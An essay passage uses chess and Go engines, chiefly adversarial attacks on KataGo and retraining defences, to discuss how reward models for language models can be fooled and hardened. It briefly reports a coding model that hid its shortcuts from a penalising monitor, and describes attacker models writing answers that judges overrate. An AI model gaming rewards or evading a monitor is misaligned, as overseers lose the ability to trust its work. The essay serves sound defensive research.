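Averaging helps AlphaZero to the extent that its errors differ from position to position. Wong and colleagues found that training against one judge also made cheating harder for three others to detect, so judges evidently share some weaknesses. Averaging the judgments of several similar language models would probably remove random disagreements but leave their common biases in place.

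Leela learned from the results of games, and Stockfish's developers use more games to test the network they trained on Leela's evaluations. Game results can therefore expose an error that both networks share. This makes Stockfish a poor precedent for training one judge on another's judgments if the first judge learned only what raters liked and developers test the second by its agreement with the first, because no step in that process can reveal a shared error.

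### When nobody can read the weights

When Berliner's backgammon program made a surprising move, he could list how much each term had contributed. The first NNUE network had more than 10 million weights in its first layer alone, and none of them corresponded to an idea such as king safety. If the network overrates a certain attack, no programmer can find the responsible weight and lower it. The developers have to change the training positions, the inputs or the teacher, train a new network, and see whether it wins more games. The new network may also be worse at something else.

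Some users regretted losing the classical evaluation. The forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) includes a dispute with the developer of ShashChess, a program based on Stockfish. Another participant replied that standard Stockfish had never let users edit the evaluation's parameters, and that anyone who wanted the old code could keep a copy.

Researchers can recover part of what a network is doing. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) applies the part of Leela that chooses moves to the network's earlier layers to see which move each would produce, and tests those choices on 10,000 puzzles and in a tournament. This can show where in the network a preference arises, but not how to change it without disturbing others.

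Extra outputs are a simpler aid. Users learn more from Leela's separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss, or from KataGo's predicted margin, than from a single number, and they can check each of these outputs against finished games. A rubric gives a developer a similar breakdown of a reward, and people can check some of its items, such as whether a cited source exists, much more reliably than an overall grade.

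Chess programmers gave up readable terms after they had tested the network over tens of thousands of games and found it better. They also knew that deleting the last of the old code would lower the engine's rating by about 2 Elo points. A reward designer who replaces explicit rules with a learned judge usually has no such measurement. It makes sense to keep the rules that a computer can check exactly, even if the judge appears to cover them, and to investigate the answers for which the rules and the judge give different results.

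## Finding remaining faults with hostile opponents

In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top chess engine of the time, in a 271-move game with three minutes per side. Copeland, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, describes how Nakamura let the engine gain space until the pawns blocked each other completely, then twice let it win a rook for a bishop or knight. A material count using Shannon's values would have put Rybka four points ahead, but rooks need open lines and the blocked pawns left none.

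Neither side could make progress, so the game was heading for a draw under the rule that applies when fifty moves by each side pass without a capture or a pawn move. A draw scores 0, which is a large drop for a program that scores itself well ahead. Rybka avoided the draw by pushing a pawn to open the position, which was a serious mistake. Nakamura eventually broke through, turned most of his pawns into bishops and gave checkmate.

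The result is weak evidence about Rybka's weights, because the engine was very short of time by then and missed a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent can't break. With more time, it might have drawn. The chess blogger Mackenzie provides a better test of the evaluation. He once drew against the program Fritz after losing two exchanges, because the position was blocked. He later gave a position from that game to a newer version, Fritz 9. After fifteen minutes of analysis, it still scored the side with the extra material at +2.6, although that side had no obvious way to open lines for its rooks.

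A test match between two versions of Rybka would rarely have exposed this fault. Neither version was likely to give up two exchanges for a blockade, because its own evaluation function would score it as far behind. An ordinary game reaches only positions that both players' moves lead to, and a program chooses its moves with the same evaluation function that the match is supposed to test. The program avoids positions that the function scores too low, and although it may aim for positions scored too high, it loses only if the opponent can exploit the error.

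Opponents who looked for weaknesses found them. Copeland remembers that masters learned by trial and error how to hold the engine to a draw, and that it repeated its mistakes from game to game. Players below master strength had learned to mislead Samuel's checkers program in much the same way. Engines have had trouble with blocked positions ever since, though recent versions of Stockfish have less.

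### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues automated the search for weaknesses by freezing a copy of KataGo and training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary played KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Samuel had warned that aiming for the best-looking position works only if the opponent cooperates, and these predictions let the adversary find positions where KataGo would do so.

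The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full version of KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early versions. As it improved, they moved to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

The first adversary exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, stones left on the board count even if the opponent could easily have captured them. KataGo passed while a few such stones still stood in its territory. The adversary then passed too and won, because KataGo got no points for that area. After training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

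The researchers blocked the trick with a rule forbidding KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule worked because it covers every case, whereas Liu and colleagues' patches for legal loopholes mostly blocked one visible version of a trick.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It found a much deeper fault, which was also present in the unpatched program. The table gives the adversary's results against the unpatched program. Search is measured in visits, which are roughly the same as AlphaZero's simulations.

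| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two percentages could each be off by more than ten points, because they come from only 50 games. Search clearly helped, but no practical amount would have been enough.

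The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, and then surrounding the ring from outside. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. Often the estimate fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the whole ring.

People can use the adversary's plan without its advantage of unlimited queries to a copy of KataGo's network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The plan also worked against Leela Zero, another strong Go program, and other players have since used it against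 several more.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either fault before.

### Why KataGo misjudged the rings

In Go, connected stones form a group and are captured together. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. When two groups are trying to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually wins.

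In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author David Wu suggests that the network miscounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a chain with ends, but in a ring the totals can keep going round and count the same liberties again.

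Suppose a ring has 6 liberties and the group it is racing against has 8. If the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12 and predicts that the ring will win by a wide margin, when the ring is about to die.

Wu supports this explanation with edited positions in which he breaks the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded. The misjudgment then disappears. He was over 70% confident in the general idea, including the shortage of training examples. He estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a method that fails on them is still right almost all the time, and a more complicated one would improve the network's results very little.

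Match testing can hardly detect a fault that rare. By the earlier formula, if the fault prevents a win in one game out of 1,000, a match would need about 2.7 million games to show that a repair had helped. Self-play makes the problem worse, since both players misjudge the ring and neither tries to capture it. An adversary that produces a ring in nearly every game exposes the fault within a few dozen games.

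### Retraining on the attack

The obvious repair is to train the network on more rings. Since December 2022, Wu has started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the attack is under way. The share began at 0.08% and later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

This worked against the original adversary. According to the research project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it. But Wang and colleagues resumed the adversary's training against the new network. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 with 100,000. It still built rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

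*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on later versions. A December 2023 network had received more than twice as much training on attack positions, yet a newly trained adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits, again with rings.

Another adversary, which started from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings, found an unrelated fault. KataGo would needlessly let it capture two stones, planning to take one back. The rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal, so a group that had seemed dead survived. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider that network superhuman, although it did worse against deeper search. KataGo's training had included the repetition rule, and one of the network's inputs marks moves that the rule forbids.

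In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, more oblong rings and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds and a different network

Starting games from hand-picked positions might not train the defender enough, so Tseng and colleagues tried a more systematic version in which the attacker and defender took turns training. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender.

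With 256 visits, the defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on. With enough search, it also usually beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, so it wasn't forgetting old defenses as it learned new ones. But the final attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as the final defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also trained a new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. With less than 5% of the defender's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It had also learned to build rings. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, whereas the original adversary had won 97.3% against the undefended KataGo at the same number of visits. The rounds had therefore made low-compute attacks much less effective against deep search, but they had not taught the network to judge rings in general.

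The third defence used a transformer, a network in which each layer can connect any two points on the board directly. This might avoid the fault if it came from passing information between neighbouring points. No strong transformer-based Go program existed, so the team trained one from scratch by self-play. At 32,768 visits it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. It lost most of its games to a version of that adversary with further training.

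| Defence | Against the original adversary | Games lost to a newly trained one, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | No losses | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Few losses | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% lost at 512 visits | 78% |

The transformer result is evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on local information, but not against the part about scarce examples, because a transformer trained by self-play will also encounter few large rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to correct a mistaken method. KnightCap learned more from playing varied opponents than from playing itself, and the same may be true of much stronger programs.

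A different network design can still help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated transformer layers with the usual local ones. In 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary won 70% against an ordinary network and 24% against the mixed one. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Tseng and colleagues had found that a fixed attack is easier to stop than a newly trained one.

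The KataGo project switched its own training to transformers in August 2026, and its strongest network is now a transformer. The transformers are stronger and more efficient than the older networks, but KataGo did not lose to the adversary for lack of strength or efficiency.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that after retraining, KataGo correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings vary in size, in what lies inside them and in how many liberties they share with the enemy, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. A person can usually learn the idea from a few cases. Tseng and colleagues say the same of their new attacks, whose differences were subtle to human players and made the attacks no harder for them to defend against.

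There are reasons to think more training could eventually work. When Wang and colleagues resumed their attack against the retrained network, it took more compute to reach the same win rate than it had against the original. But in the nine-round experiment, the new adversary learned to beat shallow search sooner than the original adversary did. Attacking in that experiment took 18 times as much compute as defending, so a way to generate varied attacks with less compute would allow many more rounds. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a whole population of different players. So far, though, they have always managed to train an adversary that beats the latest defence.

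### Hostile search against a reward model

A reward model has the same weakness as KataGo's network. It learns from answers that ordinary models write, and its errors on other answers stay hidden until something searches for them. Training a language model to maximize the reward is one such search. Before that training, developers can search more deliberately and retrain the reward model on the errors they find.

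*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks for a reward model's faults with an attacker, a second language model trained by reinforcement learning to write bad answers that the reward model overrates. To identify these answers without asking people about each one, the method scores them with several reward models and selects those that the target model scores highly but for which the models' scores differ widely. It collects these answers throughout the attacker's training and uses them to train the target model.

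Suppose the target model gives three answers 9 points each, and another reward model gives them 8, 6 and 1. The 8 is not suspicious. The 1 suggests that the target model has badly overrated the third answer. The 6 is harder to interpret, because both models may rate the second answer as good and differ only in degree. According to the paper, a search for disagreement alone could collect many answers like the second, which would be poor examples of cheating.

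*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combines several kinds of adversarial training to retrain reward models at medium and high strength, then uses them to train two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The Llama models' word probabilities drifted furthest from their original values with the ordinary reward model, less with medium adversarial training and least with high.

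Another language model, used as a judge, preferred the answers of the models trained with the retrained reward models. The retraining therefore seems to have reduced drift by removing some of the incentive to write strange answers, not just by making the language model learn less. The stronger version reduced drift further without a statistically significant gain in the judge's preference.

This result is more encouraging than the ones from Go, but it doesn't contradict them. Tseng and colleagues trained each adversary solely to beat one program. A developer training a chatbot usually penalises drift from the starting model and stops after a limited time, so the search for faults in the reward model is weaker. Retraining the reward model may be good enough for training a chatbot, even if a determined attacker could still find nonsense that scores highly. This will become less likely if developers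 train for longer or relax the penalty.

The reward-model results don't show that retraining generalises well either. Go should have been an easier case than reward modelling, because KataGo was far stronger than any human, its opponents could make only legal moves, and defending against attacks doesn't conflict with playing well. An attacker on a reward model can write any text. HACKTRACE's coding model learned to leave comments out of its shortcuts once a monitor was penalising them, much as the Go adversaries adapted by moving or reshaping their rings.

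### Deciding that an answer is bad

KataGo predicted a win with 99% confidence, then lost a ring of stones and the game, so no one had to judge whether its evaluation was wrong. Wang and colleagues could therefore train the adversary on final results alone, let it play millions of moves that no expert reviewed, and trust the resulting win rate.

A search for bad answers has no such result, so a person or a model has to judge whether each answer is bad. A strange answer with a high score may be unusually good, and retraining on it would punish originality, as Yu and colleagues' penalty could. People can check only a small share of the answers an automated search produces. A language model can check all of them, but training against one judge can produce answers that also fool other judges, as Wong and colleagues found.

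Looking for disagreement between reward models takes even less effort, but it can miss faults that the models share. Wu tried the ring positions on three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them in the same way as KataGo. If Wang and colleagues had looked for positions on which the programs disagreed, they would probably have missed the most important fault the programs shared. They found it because they determined the winner by the rules, which none of the programs could influence.

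Reward models are likely to share faults for similar reasons, since many developers start from the same few base models and train them on overlapping collections of human preferences. An attacker that searches for disagreement between models can find errors peculiar to one of them, such as scoring answers higher for no clear reason when they contain a certain phrase, but it will miss a fluent false answer that every model scores highly.

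Hostile search is therefore most dependable on tasks where a computer can check the outcome. If an attacker can get a reward model to give a high score to code that fails hidden tests, or to a proof that a proof checker rejects, the error is certain and no judge is needed. On other tasks, developers could use the search to choose a few hundred suspicious answers for experts to examine closely. That would be a better use of the experts' time than checking a random sample, where exploits may be too rare to appear.

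Developers also need to keep some attacks out of the retraining so they can use them as tests. An adversary from a separate training run beat Tseng and colleagues' final defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, although the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Testing it on those attackers alone would have made the repair look nearly complete. Once developers add an attack to the training data, it can no longer serve as an independent test, and they have to train a new attacker.
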